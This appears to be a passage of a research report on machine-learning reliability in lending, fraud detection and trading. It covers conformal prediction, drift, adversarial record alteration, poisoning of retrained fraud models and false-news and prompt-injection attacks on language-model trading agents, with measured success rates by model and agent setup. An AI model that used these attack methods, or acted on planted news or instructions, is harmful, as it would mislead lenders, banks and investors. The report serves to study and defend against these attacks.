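Suppose a simple credit model was trained on applicants whose debts were between 10% and 60% of their annual income. It computes the log-odds of default as −4 + 0.05 × the debt percentage, so the probability of default is about 5% at 20% debt and about 27% at 60%. If a misplaced decimal point turns an applicant's 60% into 600%, the model outputs a probability of practically 100%. This prediction is closer to certainty than any it makes for the applicants in its training data, even though 600% is far outside the range it was trained on.

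Many neural networks behave in a similar way. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a widely used type makes near-certain predictions for almost any input far enough from the training data. Like these networks, models built from decision trees give no warning that an input is unfamiliar, but they fail differently. A standard tree predicts an average of past cases, so it gives a house twice as large as any in its training data much the same price as the largest one in that data.

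### Conformal prediction and abstention

**Conformal prediction** replaces the model's own confidence with a record of its past errors. It works with any model and proceeds in three steps:

1. Set aside some cases with known outcomes that the model did not learn from, known as calibration cases.
2. Compute the model's error on each and sort the errors by size.
3. For 90% coverage with *n* calibration cases, take the error ranked 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, and add and subtract it from each new prediction.

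With 99 past house sales, the 90th smallest error sets the range. If that error is $28,000, a house the model prices at $400,000 gets a range from $372,000 to $428,000. Ranges made this way contain the true price at least 90% of the time, on average over many sets of calibration cases and new houses.

For a yes-or-no question, the method produces a set of answers instead of a range. For a loan applicant, the set might contain "repay", "default", both or, occasionally, neither. The software can then abstain unless the set contains exactly one answer, and a person can review the remaining cases.

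However, the 90% does not apply to the automatic decisions alone. Suppose 40% of applicants get both answers. Those sets are always right, since one of the two must happen. All the errors, up to 10% of all applicants, then fall among the other 60%, where the error rate can reach one in six. A lender that wants 90% accuracy on its automatic decisions has to check their accuracy separately.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that the calibration cases and the new case could have arrived in any order. A shift in the data breaks this assumption. Suppose the model's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and a range of $28,000 either way covers 90% of houses. If the market then cools and forecasts become $20,000 too high on average, the same ranges cover only about 68% of houses. Their width stays the same, so nothing in the output shows the change.

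Researchers have developed partial remedies. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. This helps when the mix of cases changes, but not when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Gibbs and Candès (2021) widen the ranges after each miss and narrow them after each success. Their method can follow almost any kind of change over the long run if outcomes arrive quickly. Some card fraud outcomes arrive within days, but mortgage outcomes may take years.

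### What recent experiments found

Two studies from 2025 examined how the passage of time affects models of tabular data, the rows and columns that banks and tax offices mostly use. For *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues assembled eight datasets from industrial uses and data science competitions, including loan defaults and Moscow house prices. They compared tests on randomly selected cases with tests on cases later than the training data. The random test is easier because the model has already learned from cases in the same weeks.

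The methods ranked differently in the two kinds of test. Boosted decision trees and fairly simple neural networks did best on the new datasets. More complex networks, including some that look up similar past cases, lost much of the advantage they had shown on older benchmarks. A bank that uses a random test to choose its model may therefore choose the wrong one.

Cai and Ye, in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, used the same eight datasets to study how developers select a model. Developers often reserve the newest part of the training period for comparing versions of a model, so the chosen version never learns from the most recent cases. Reserving cases at random worked better, partly because the model could then learn from some recent cases.

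This is consistent with the first study, because a random selection can help in building a model even though it is misleading as a final test of how the model will perform in future. Both studies measured how well models predict later cases, and neither tested whether an alarm such as the PSI would have gone off in time.

In *TableShift* (2023), an earlier benchmark of 15 prediction tasks by Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, the loss of accuracy was closely related to changes in how common each outcome was. For a lender, such a change would be a rise in its default rate, which it cannot measure by monitoring application forms alone.

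### What false alarms cost, and who bears the cost

A detector that looks accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if bad records are rare. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a day, of which 10 contain corrupted data. Its detector flags nine of the 10 and only 2% of the sound applications. Reviewers get about 209 cases a day, of which about 200 are sound. At 10 minutes each, the reviews take about 35 hours a day, which is work for about five full-time staff. If the lender has only two, they will fall behind or approve cases without checking them properly.

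The DGFiP can accept a false alarm rate above 60% because an official can dismiss an image of a tarpaulin in moments and the owner never hears about it. A false alarm on a loan application affects the applicant, who may have to find documents and wait several days, and may lose the car to another buyer.

These delays more often affect honest people with unusual records, such as recent immigrants, the self-employed, seasonal workers and widows who have never borrowed in their own name. Suppose recent immigrants are 5% of the lender's applicants, and the detector flags 15% of them but only 1.3% of everyone else. The overall rate is still about 2%, but immigrants make up about 38% of the people who wait for a review, even though they are no more likely to have false data.

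Conformal prediction can hide the same problem. A method with 90% coverage overall might cover only 52% of a group that makes up 5% of applicants, and 92% of everyone else. The lender can calibrate each group separately to give both 90% coverage, if it has enough past cases and the law allows it to use the characteristic that defines the group. But the smaller group will then usually get wider ranges or more double answers, and the abstention rule will send even more of its members to review.

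Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues found a related effect in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2025). They gave people sets of possible answers to help with classification tasks. The sets improved accuracy more for some groups than for others, and equalising coverage made these differences larger. Giving each group sets of similar size led to smaller differences than equalising coverage did. The tasks involved images, text and sound, so the result may not hold for loan officers.

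More data on people who are unlike those in the training data would reduce the number of reviews without lowering the standard of the check. To collect it, a lender has to record what each review found and use the results when it retrains the model. It should also review a small random sample of the cases that the detector passed, because the flagged cases don't include the ones it missed. If reviewers clear nearly all the immigrants whom the detector flags, the lender has good reason to change the detector for immigrants.

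## Altered records in fraud and credit models: what the experiments show

A record that someone alters on purpose usually looks ordinary. Researchers have built such records, called adversarial inputs, for fraud and credit models and counted how many decisions they change. Most experiments use public or partly simulated data, and there is little evidence on how often real fraudsters do anything similar.

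### How a small change alters a decision

The simple credit model with the misplaced decimal point computes the log-odds of default as −4 + 0.05 × the debt percentage. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 15%. An applicant who owes $23,500 and earns $50,000 has a debt percentage of 47, which gives a probability of 16.1%, so the lender refuses him. If he instead states an income of $53,000, a 6% overstatement that doesn't look odd, the percentage falls to 44.3 and the probability to 14.4%, so the lender approves the loan.

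This worked because he was close to the cut-off. When a model uses many fields, several small changes can add up. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which way to move each field by using the gradient, which gives the change in the score for a tiny change in each input. The method comes largely from image recognition, where an attacker can shift thousands of pixels slightly without anyone seeing a difference.

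A financial record leaves much less room. Amounts must stay positive, a card cannot be partly Visa and partly Mastercard, and arithmetic links some fields to others. The applicant also supplies only some of the fields:

| Field | Where it comes from | Can the applicant falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Application form | Yes, unless the lender checks it |
| Loan amount and term | The applicant's request | No, since a request is neither true nor false |
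| Monthly instalment | A formula | Only by breaking the link with the loan amount, rate or term |
| Missed payments, number of accounts | Credit bureau | Not directly |
| The lender's own risk score | The lender | Not directly |

### The instalment check

For a loan of amount *L* at a monthly interest rate *r* over *t* months, the monthly instalment is *L* × *r*(1 + *r*)^*t* / ((1 + *r*)^*t* − 1). For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, (1.01)^36 = 1.4308, so the instalment is 10,000 × 0.014308 / 0.4308, or about 332. If a record for this loan shows an instalment of 250, at least one of its four numbers must be wrong. Software can reject such records before scoring, allowing a small tolerance for rounding.

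The check takes one calculation per record, but it only tests whether the fields are consistent with each other. An instalment of 250 fits a loan of about 7,527, so a record changed to show both numbers would pass. The formula does not use income, so the applicant who claimed $53,000 would also pass.

### FraudBench: three ways to count successful alterations

Rules like this one affect how researchers should test a model. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, ran the same attacks on the same models and changed only the way they enforced the rules. They used four public datasets:

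| Dataset | Records | Frauds or defaults | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because the fields are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories, no negative amounts |
| Lending Club, loans | 1,340,968 | 20% | Instalment formula, valid categories, no more open accounts than total accounts |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories, plausible ranges |

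The models were a neural network, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and an ensemble that averages the outputs of these two and a logistic regression. The main attack used the neural network's gradient and could change each numeric field by up to a tenth of a standard deviation, which is roughly $800 for a Lending Club loan amount.

Under the first protocol, the attack could write any values it liked. The second used the same altered records but discarded those that broke a rule. The third repaired the record after each step of the attack, for example by recalculating the instalment whenever the loan amount changed. A stricter version of the third also froze the fields that an attacker could not control. A success is an altered record that obeys every rule and changes the model's decision. These are the average counts for the neural network without any defence:

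| Dataset | Invalid records filtered out afterwards | Rules built into the attack | Rules built in, attacker's own fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The Lending Club model's 3.7 is low because the unconstrained attack ignored the instalment formula, so only about one in a thousand of the altered records that changed a decision was valid. If the attack lowered a loan from 10,000 to 9,800 and left the instalment at 332, the filter rejected the record. Once the test recalculated the instalment as 325.50, the same change counted. The low figure is therefore little evidence that the model resists tampering. A lender that relied on it would conclude that its validity checks stop nearly all tampering, when they stop only tampering that ignores the checks.

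Freezing fields increased the successes on Lending Club even though it gave the attacker less freedom, probably because it stopped the altered records from breaking rules. Based on the published counts and success rates, the attack changed about 2,830 decisions in both versions, but without the freeze about a quarter of those records broke some rule. With the freeze, all of them were valid, since frozen fields cannot break a rule such as the one on open accounts.

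On IEEE-CIS, freezing fields cut the successes from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the fraud model getting much of its information from fields that the payment company controls, whereas the loan model depends on fields that the borrower can influence. A lender designing a model can give less weight to unverified fields or verify those that matter most. The exact figure depends on the researchers' list of fields an attacker can change, which they call conservative.

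The 2,832.3 changed decisions are about 11% of the test set, which had about 26,800 loans. However, the attack counted as successful if it changed a decision in either direction, including a refusal of someone the model had approved, which no applicant would want. The researchers also let the attacker change the loan amount and term, and someone who asks for a slightly smaller loan and gets it has not deceived anyone. The number of lies that would benefit an applicant is therefore probably lower, though nobody has published it.

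### Why adversarial training beat clipping

Zeng and colleagues then compared defences. **Adversarial training** adds altered records with their correct labels to the training data, so that the model learns to decide such cases correctly. **Clipping** resets any numeric value more than three standard deviations from the average to that limit.

The experiments measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if the model ranks frauds or defaults above good cases. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of bad cases, which is 0.20 for Lending Club.

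| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

The attacks in this table obey the rules and change only the attacker's own fields. On Lending Club, the score of 0.105 is about as low as the measure can go with 20% defaults, which means the attacked model ranked practically every defaulter as safer than every borrower who repaid. Adversarial training brought the score back to its level without an attack, but that level is not far above a random ranking.

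Clipping failed because it only changes extreme values, and this attack works without them. A field altered by a tenth of a standard deviation almost always stays within the limits, so clipping leaves the alteration in place. Clipping also changes some genuine records. An unusually large payment can be a sign of fraud, and reducing it to the limit may remove that sign, which would explain why clipping did worse than no defence on two datasets.

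Zeng and colleagues call clipping "input validation", but the result is not evidence against validity checks in general. Clipping changes extreme values without flagging them and then scores the record, whereas the instalment check rejects inconsistent records.

Adversarial training had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers trained and tested the model with the same kind of attack at the same strength. It did not help on the anonymised card data, where the ensemble scored best, at 0.794 compared with 0.598 for the undefended network. The ensemble did very badly on the other three datasets, and the card result is weak evidence because the test set contained only about ten frauds.

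### Limits of FraudBench

The researchers used a random tenth of each dataset and repeated each experiment only three times. They treated the records as static, so the tests do not cover a fraudster who adapts over several weeks or a customer whose habits change. They limited the statistical distance of each change but did not account for its financial cost. For example, a fraudster has to spend $800 to make a real payment of that size, but someone can overstate their income by $800 for free.

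The gap in model coverage matters more for banks, because decision trees remain a common choice for fraud detection and the gradient attack cannot run on them. The researchers attacked trees with a method that needs only the model's outputs, but they did not run it with the rules built in. Their most realistic test therefore covers the neural network and the ensemble, but not the tree model on its own. For that model they had to rely on the first two protocols, which gave conflicting results. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranked as the most robust of the three models and XGBoost as the least when the attack ignored the rules, but the order reversed after filtering.

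### Adversarial training for peer-to-peer loans

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether adversarial training still works against a kind of attack that was absent from the training data. The researchers used about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, which at the time matched borrowers with individual investors. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (the type of network behind language models) adapted to tables.

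The experiments used four kinds of alteration. Two follow the model's gradient, one in a single step and the other in 40 small ones. A third, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that reverses the decision. The fourth requires no knowledge of the model and sets randomly chosen fields to their minimum or maximum, which resembles careless falsification or corrupted data.

All four could alter only six fields: income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, share of the card limit in use, loan purpose and postcode. Even this list gives the attacker more control than a real applicant would have. Lenders normally get card balances from a credit bureau, and if an applicant lowers her balance by paying off the card, the new figure is accurate.

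These are the shares of eventual defaulters whom the transformer identified, rounded to whole percentages:

| Test records | Ordinary training | Trained on the one-step attack | Trained on all four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76% | 68% | 75% |
| One-step gradient attack | 66% | 94% | 95% |
| DeepFool | 51% | 65% | 76% |
| Random corruption | 74% | 66% | 73% |

Training on one attack helped greatly against that attack and a related 40-step attack, somewhat against DeepFool, but not against random corruption. Mixed training gave the most even results. A lender that tests its defence only against the attack it trained on will overestimate its protection.

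Surprisingly, the model found 94% of defaulters after an attack and only 76% without one. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the gradient attacks shift the fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. The effect is especially strong because these attacks altered only the records of people who later defaulted, so any trace of tampering identified a defaulter. Many real applicants who exaggerate their income go on to repay, so tampering would be a much weaker sign of default, and the 94% is not an estimate of what a lender could achieve.

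The transformer's accuracy on unaltered records varied little with the training method. It was 82.4% after ordinary training, 84.6% after one-step training and 82.5% after mixed training. However, the version trained on the one-step attack missed more defaulters and refused fewer good borrowers, a shift that matters to a lender but is not visible in the accuracy figure. This version still ranked applicants almost as well as the ordinarily trained one, so a stricter cut-off could largely undo the shift. Mixed training caused almost no such shift.

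The paper describes its attacks as "stylised approximations" that do not fully reflect the links between fields, borrowers' incentives or lenders' checks. For example, a change in income should also change the debt-to-income ratio. Repeating the experiments on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender, produced the same pattern, although the models were less accurate overall. The paper concludes that each lender would need to validate the method on its own data.

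Before any attack, their credit models also performed much better than FraudBench's, although both studies used Lending Club loans. The studies prepared the data differently and chose different fields, which is a good reason not to apply either study's figures to a working lender.

### Poisoning a fraud model that keeps learning

In fraud detection, a successful alteration can also affect later decisions, because banks regularly retrain their models on recent payments to keep up with drift. If the model passes a fraudulent payment and nobody reports it, the payment enters the training data labelled "legitimate", and the next version of the model learns to treat similar payments as normal. A fraudster can therefore poison the training data without access to the bank's database.

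*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated attacks on fraud detection models using transfers from an Italian bank. The legitimate transfers were real and anonymised, and the frauds were mostly artificial. In each run, an attacker stole from 30 customers over eight weeks while the bank retrained its model weekly or every two weeks. The researchers tested six types of model against attackers with three levels of knowledge of the bank's system, from none to complete.

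Without a special defence, the attacker who knew nothing stole between about €42,000 and €350,000, depending on the model and on how greedy the attacker was. The attacker who knew everything stole up to about €1 million and was never caught. In the more realistic cases, the models eventually flagged a fraud against 53% to 91% of the victims, but often after the attacker had stolen a good deal of money.

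Paladini and colleagues propose a form of adversarial training as a defence. Before any attack, the bank modifies ordinary payments to create artificial frauds, then adds the ones its model misses to the training data, labelled as fraud. The table shows average losses to an attacker with no knowledge of the system when the bank retrains every two weeks.

| Fraud model | No special defence | With artificial frauds in training | Change |
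|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | €186,700 | €1,300 | −99% |
| Random forest | €54,700 | €3,800 | −93% |
| Support vector machine | €290,800 | €25,000 | −91% |
| Logistic regression | €256,500 | €63,000 | −75% |
| Neural network | €266,800 | €113,900 | −57% |
| Active learning | €52,800 | €49,500 | −6% |

The defence reduced average losses by 24% to 76% against an attacker who knew everything, including the defence itself. It also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. A bank that previously stopped 1,000 legitimate payments a day would stop between about 1,130 and 1,830.

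Searching the training data for unusual payments did not consistently help, because the fraudulent payments were made to resemble the victims' usual ones. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that predict a number rather than detect fraud. When the poisoned records were as inconspicuous as the attack could make them, most of the defences tested did more harm than good.

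The Italian losses are probably higher than a real attack would cause. Even the attacker with no knowledge of the fraud model could practise on genuine transfers from the same bank and watch the victims' accounts, and the researchers admit that such data is hard to get. In the simulation, thefts from a customer stopped only once the model had flagged a fraud. Real customers also notice missing money and call the bank, which stops the thefts and corrects the labels. The main experiment did not include a run without retraining, so it does not separate the losses caused by poisoning from those caused by a model that was already easy to fool.

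A simpler defence relies on customers' complaints. A bank could wait several weeks before treating an unflagged payment as legitimate for training, so that most victims have had time to object, while still training on confirmed frauds immediately. The model would then be slower to learn new but honest habits, such as a change in how people pay, and would raise more false alarms until it caught up.

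More recent work on poisoning fraud models is less convincing. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) describes an insurance fraud model whose detection rate fell from 88% to 47% and overall accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5% after poisoning. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, repeats the result and adds that flipping 5% of the labels was enough to cause it.

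The published figures do not seem to fit a single test set. Together with the F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, they imply that about 8% of the test claims were fraudulent before the attack and about 20% after it. Either the test data changed along with the training data or some of the numbers are wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how much damage a few false labels can do. The attack also requires changing labels in the insurer's records, which an ordinary claimant cannot do.

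### Do real fraudsters do this?

One objection to this research is that criminals have easier methods than calculating gradients. The evidence largely supports this objection, but most of that evidence comes from computer security. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with industry, could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites similar work that found no concrete evidence of intruders evading detection this way. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that security staff give such attacks low priority because real attackers use simpler ones.

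*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews many entries from lists of "real-world" attacks on machine learning. It finds that some were demonstrations by academics without malice, and that others would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

The cases with known fraudsters fit this pattern, since the fraudsters did not need to know anything about a model. The people who got past ID.me's face recognition used masks and wigs, and the claimants in Denmark sent in papers that looked right.

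But the objection concerns the method more than the risk. The applicant who raised his income from $50,000 to $53,000 didn't need a gradient; he only had to guess that a higher income helps. Researchers use gradients mainly because they are a quick way to find a model's weak points. The results show what a well-informed attacker could do, and an ordinary liar will usually achieve less. The Italian simulation did not use gradients, and its attacker still stole large sums.

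Evidence from working fraud and credit systems is scarce, and banks have little reason to publish their failures. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) notes that fraudsters face obstacles that attackers of image models do not, such as a limited budget and a detection system that changes over time. It calls for research on how serious each kind of attack is in practice, and none of the later experiments settles this.

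Even a bank's own records would understate the problem, because a successful alteration leaves little trace. If a borrower lies about her income and then defaults, the loan looks like any other bad loan, and if she repays, nobody has a reason to check. Lenders therefore have much less reason than fraud teams to treat the lack of known cases as evidence that alteration is rare, because fraud teams hear from customers whose money has gone.

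A lender could estimate how often false incomes lead to approvals without knowing how applicants choose the false figures. It would take a random sample of approved loans, check the stated incomes against payroll or tax records, and rescore each loan with the true figure. The share of approvals that turn into refusals would be its estimate. If the share is high, verifying income for applicants near the cut-off is likely to be a better first step than adversarial training, because it works however the applicant arrived at the number, though it means more paperwork for honest applicants.

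## False news and automated trading

False news moved markets well before language models could trade. Trading software that reads the news takes in free text, some of it from sites where anyone can post, so an attacker can feed it false information without breaking into any system. A loan applicant who lies has to do so in fixed fields, some of which the lender can check. Researchers use the term **information injection** for false but ordinary-looking content that an AI agent (here, a language model that can place orders) accepts as evidence. It differs from prompt injection, in which the added text gives the model an instruction.

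### The Associated Press tweet of 2013

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a US news agency, and reported explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost $136 billion in value in about two minutes, according to *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013). The index recovered within minutes, once it was clear that the tweet was false.

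The $136 billion is a fall in the companies' total market value, not a sum that investors lost. Most shareholders did not trade in those minutes and were no poorer afterwards. People who sold during the fall lost money to those who bought from them.

It is unclear how much of the fall was due to algorithms. Reuters reported that some traders blamed automatic electronic trading, which is plausible given the speed of the fall. At least two kinds of program could have been involved. Some read headlines and trade on the words. Others read no news and sell when prices drop, so they would have joined in after a few people had sold because of the tweet. The Conversation noted soon afterwards that nobody had established whether news-reading software caused the fall. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said it was looking into the episode.

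### The tariff headline of 2025

On 7 April 2025, when share prices were already falling because of new US tariffs, a false headline said that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on the tariffs. The times below come from NPR (2025), NBC News and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:30 | Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, gives a noncommittal answer when Fox News asks him about a pause |
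| 10:11 | An X account with about 1,100 followers posts that Trump is considering a pause for every country except China |
| About 10:13 | An account with more than 850,000 followers posts the same headline |
| About 10:15 | An anchor on the business channel CNBC reads it out and says the source is unclear |
| By 10:18 | CNBC shows it in a banner, after an employee wrongly believes that colleagues have confirmed it |
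| 10:20 | Reuters publishes it, citing CNBC |

The White House then denied the story, and CNBC and Reuters corrected it. The confusion lasted less than half an hour, according to AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of the gain. NPR put the swing in share values between 10:08 and 10:18 at $2.4 trillion.

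Many investors use software that scans text for signals to buy or sell, according to NBC News, but nobody has published how much of that morning's trading the software did. People on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange also reacted, cheering at about 10:12, according to NPR, which cited CNN.

By 10:20 a cautious investor could have found the claim at two established news organisations, but Reuters had taken it from CNBC, and CNBC had no confirmed source. The market's reaction also helped spread the headline, because CNBC first mentioned it to explain why prices were rising. A plausibility check would not have helped much either, since Trump announced a pause of this kind two days later.

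### How Wang and Saxena tested a trading agent

In both cases, investigators can only guess how much of the reaction came from software. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, directly measured how one program reacted. Their agent is about 130 lines of code around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each of 15 US stocks, it receives the price, technical indicators (figures calculated from past prices), its cash and holdings, and a block of news. It then decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade.

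The imagined attacker can post in public but cannot see or alter the agent. The researchers recorded the agent's decision on the ordinary input, then added the attack text to the news and ran the agent again. They counted the attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. Because they put the text directly into the agent's input, the experiment does not show how often a real news feed would pick up such a post.

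The full study covers about 10,000 decisions. The main comparison used 6,750 of them:

| Added text | Runs | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt injection, all types** | 3,000 | 14% |
| **False information, all types** | 3,750 | 62% |
| A specific false event | 750 | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 750 | 65% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 750 | 62% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 750 | 53% |
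| A vague change of mood about the company | 750 | 51% |

A quarter of the prompt injections tried to misuse tools that this agent did not have. Excluding those injections, the rate for prompt injection is 16%, so the gap remains large.

Two false reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue, changed the decision for all 15 stocks in every run. The ten runs for each stock were nearly identical, so Wang and Saxena count 15 successes, not 150. They give a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 100% for the success rate, because if the true rate were 78%, the chance of 15 successes in a row would be 0.78^15, or about 2.5%.

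Removing the source or the signs of urgency from the arrest story reduced its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. Adding that the story was unconfirmed reduced the success rate of the strongest texts by 60% to 80%. This suggests that the model responds to the style of breaking news as well as to the event. However, the fall from 100% to 0% comes from one story about one stock, with five runs of each version, so it does not establish a general rule.

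### Why obeying the instruction is the weakness

The agent's instructions are to follow price trends and take news into account. A prompt injection is an attempt to make the model abandon these instructions, which it usually refuses to do. But like the Danish refund clerk, who followed his procedure correctly, the agent is following its instructions when it acts on a false report of an arrest or a resignation. A model that followed them more faithfully would therefore be no safer from false reports.

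Wang and Saxena argue from this that no filter can separate false reports from true ones from the text alone, because it must treat identical text the same way. If a company's chief executive really is arrested, the first true report may read exactly like the invented one, and a filter that blocks one blocks both. Removing sources and signs of urgency from the feed would not help either, because genuine breaking news has them too. Telling true reports from false ones requires information from outside the text, such as verified provenance or market data.

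A filter can catch false text that has some other peculiarity, but it may miss the text once that peculiarity is reduced. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) planted false articles in the news that language models used to forecast events. Their filter looked for text that was unusually predictable to a language model, which is typical of machine writing. It removed all the planted articles and only 5% of the genuine ones. When the researchers made the writing more random, the filter caught just 31% of the planted articles, and the articles affected the forecasts as much as before.

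An agent can use market data to detect an invented indicator, because the real one is in its input, but it cannot use that data to confirm whether an arrest took place. The price reaction is also a poor test of whether news is true, since in 2013 and 2025 prices moved on false reports just as they would have on true ones.

### What counted as a changed decision

Counting any changed decision as a success slightly overstates the attack's strength, because the attacker may want a particular trade. In a separate test of 22 false events, Wang and Saxena also recorded the direction of each change. The agent changed its decision in 543 of 990 runs (55%) and took exactly the action the attacker intended in 474 of them (48% of all runs). In another 60 runs, it dropped a planned purchase after bad news, which an attacker might also welcome.

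A more serious problem is that the agent owned no shares in the main tests. Its instructions describe selling as a way to close a position, so a change from "hold" to "sell" may often have had no financial effect. The researchers also tested an agent that already owned the stock, but it decided to sell even without an attack, whether or not the position was in profit, so the attacks did not change its decision. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether false bad news would make an agent sell shares it would otherwise have kept, which is the situation most like 2013.

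The study also does not fully control for the effect of adding text. The researchers reran the agent 150 times without added text and found no changes, which rules out chance variation. But they did not test a harmless news item of the same length, so adding any text at all could account for some of the 62%. The unsourced version of the arrest story is a partial substitute, as it left the decision unchanged, but only for one stock.

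The forecasting study shows that such a control can matter a great deal. Five false articles moved 74% of one program's eligible forecasts from below 50% to above it, and five balanced articles on the same topic moved 30%. Without that comparison, Lu and Zhang would have attributed the full 74% to the false content. The trading agent gave much steadier answers than the forecaster, so harmless text probably had a smaller effect on it, but nobody has measured this.

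Another feature of the test works in the opposite direction. In most runs, the attack text came at the end of the news under a label that marked it as adversarial, which no real attacker would add. Wang and Saxena repeated part of the experiment with the same text as an ordinary headline at the top:

| Model | Labelled, at the end | Unlabelled, at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
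| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

A bank that tested Claude only with labelled attacks would have concluded that it was immune. The rates cover three stocks and the 12 texts that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so they are not averages over all attacks.

### Larger models, debates and hierarchies

Using a larger model only partly protected against the attacks. Five of the strongest attacks, tested on five stocks, succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against the larger GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5, a model that reasons before it answers. The study did not test the stronger models OpenAI has released since.

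Wang and Saxena explain the results by proposing that a more capable model detects when added text contradicts the rest of its input. This is consistent with GPT-4o's results, since it did not act on the invented indicators in any run but acted on the specific false events in 93% of runs. However, the explanation does not fit GPT-5, which acted on the invented indicators in 60% of runs, more often than even the small model (20%). Each rate for the invented indicators comes from only 15 runs, so the pattern may be partly due to chance.

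The researchers also divided the work among several agents, using one attack of each type on eight stocks:

| Arrangement | How it works | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One model reads everything and decides | 75% |
| Debate | Three analysts exchange views over two rounds, then a trader decides | 74% |
| Chain | A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader | 28% |
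| Hierarchy | Three specialists report to an agent that combines their views, which reports to a trader | 9% |

In the debate, the analysts repeated the false story to each other until it looked like a consensus. In the hierarchy, the agents' reports still included the false story, but the trader received it in more cautious wording alongside other evidence and usually did not act on it. The figures compare each arrangement with what the single agent would have done. If each arrangement is instead compared with its own normal decisions, the rates are 84% for the debate, 31% for the chain and 10% for the hierarchy.

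The hierarchy's 9% does not show that it can tell good evidence from bad, because the researchers did not test how it responds to true breaking news. By their own argument, a true report of an arrest could have the same wording as the false one. A hierarchy that ignores the false report would then probably ignore the true one too, unless other evidence had arrived by then. They report a false alarm rate of about zero, but they measured it on ordinary days without dramatic news. An agent that never read the news would score 0% on both measures. To show that the hierarchy can tell the difference, they would have to replay genuine announcements and count how many it acted on.

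### Results from other trading agents

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, used a stricter definition of success. They chose a target decision, either buy or sell, and looked only at days when the agents would otherwise have decided differently. The attack succeeded if the agents' final decision matched the target. They tested Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin over the first three months of 2026, after the models' training data ended.

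When 10% of the articles were false, a team of agents running on OpenAI models switched to the target on 19% to 22% of those days. Hidden instructions in 10% of the social media posts succeeded on 24% to 30% of them. The difference is too small to be statistically reliable, but the results do not suggest that false news generally works much better than prompt injection. The large gap that Wang and Saxena found may depend on their agent and on the instructions they tried to inject.

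Na and colleagues then compared ways of combining three analysts' reports. These are the success rates for false news:

| Model and target | One agent combines the reports | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, sell | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1, buy | 23.6% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3, sell | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3, buy | 66.7% | 43.4% |

The first column resembles Wang and Saxena's hierarchy, and its rates range from about 6% to 67%. Their 9% is therefore not a reliable estimate for a hierarchy with another model or another kind of attack.

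The vote is almost perfect in one row and weak in another because its result depends on the two honest analysts. The attacker controls one of the three votes, so a majority for buying requires at least one honest analyst to favour it too. With GPT-4.1, at least one did on 44.6% of the days that counted, almost exactly the attack's success rate of 44.2%. When the attacker corrupted two analysts' sources, the success rate rose to 68.7%.

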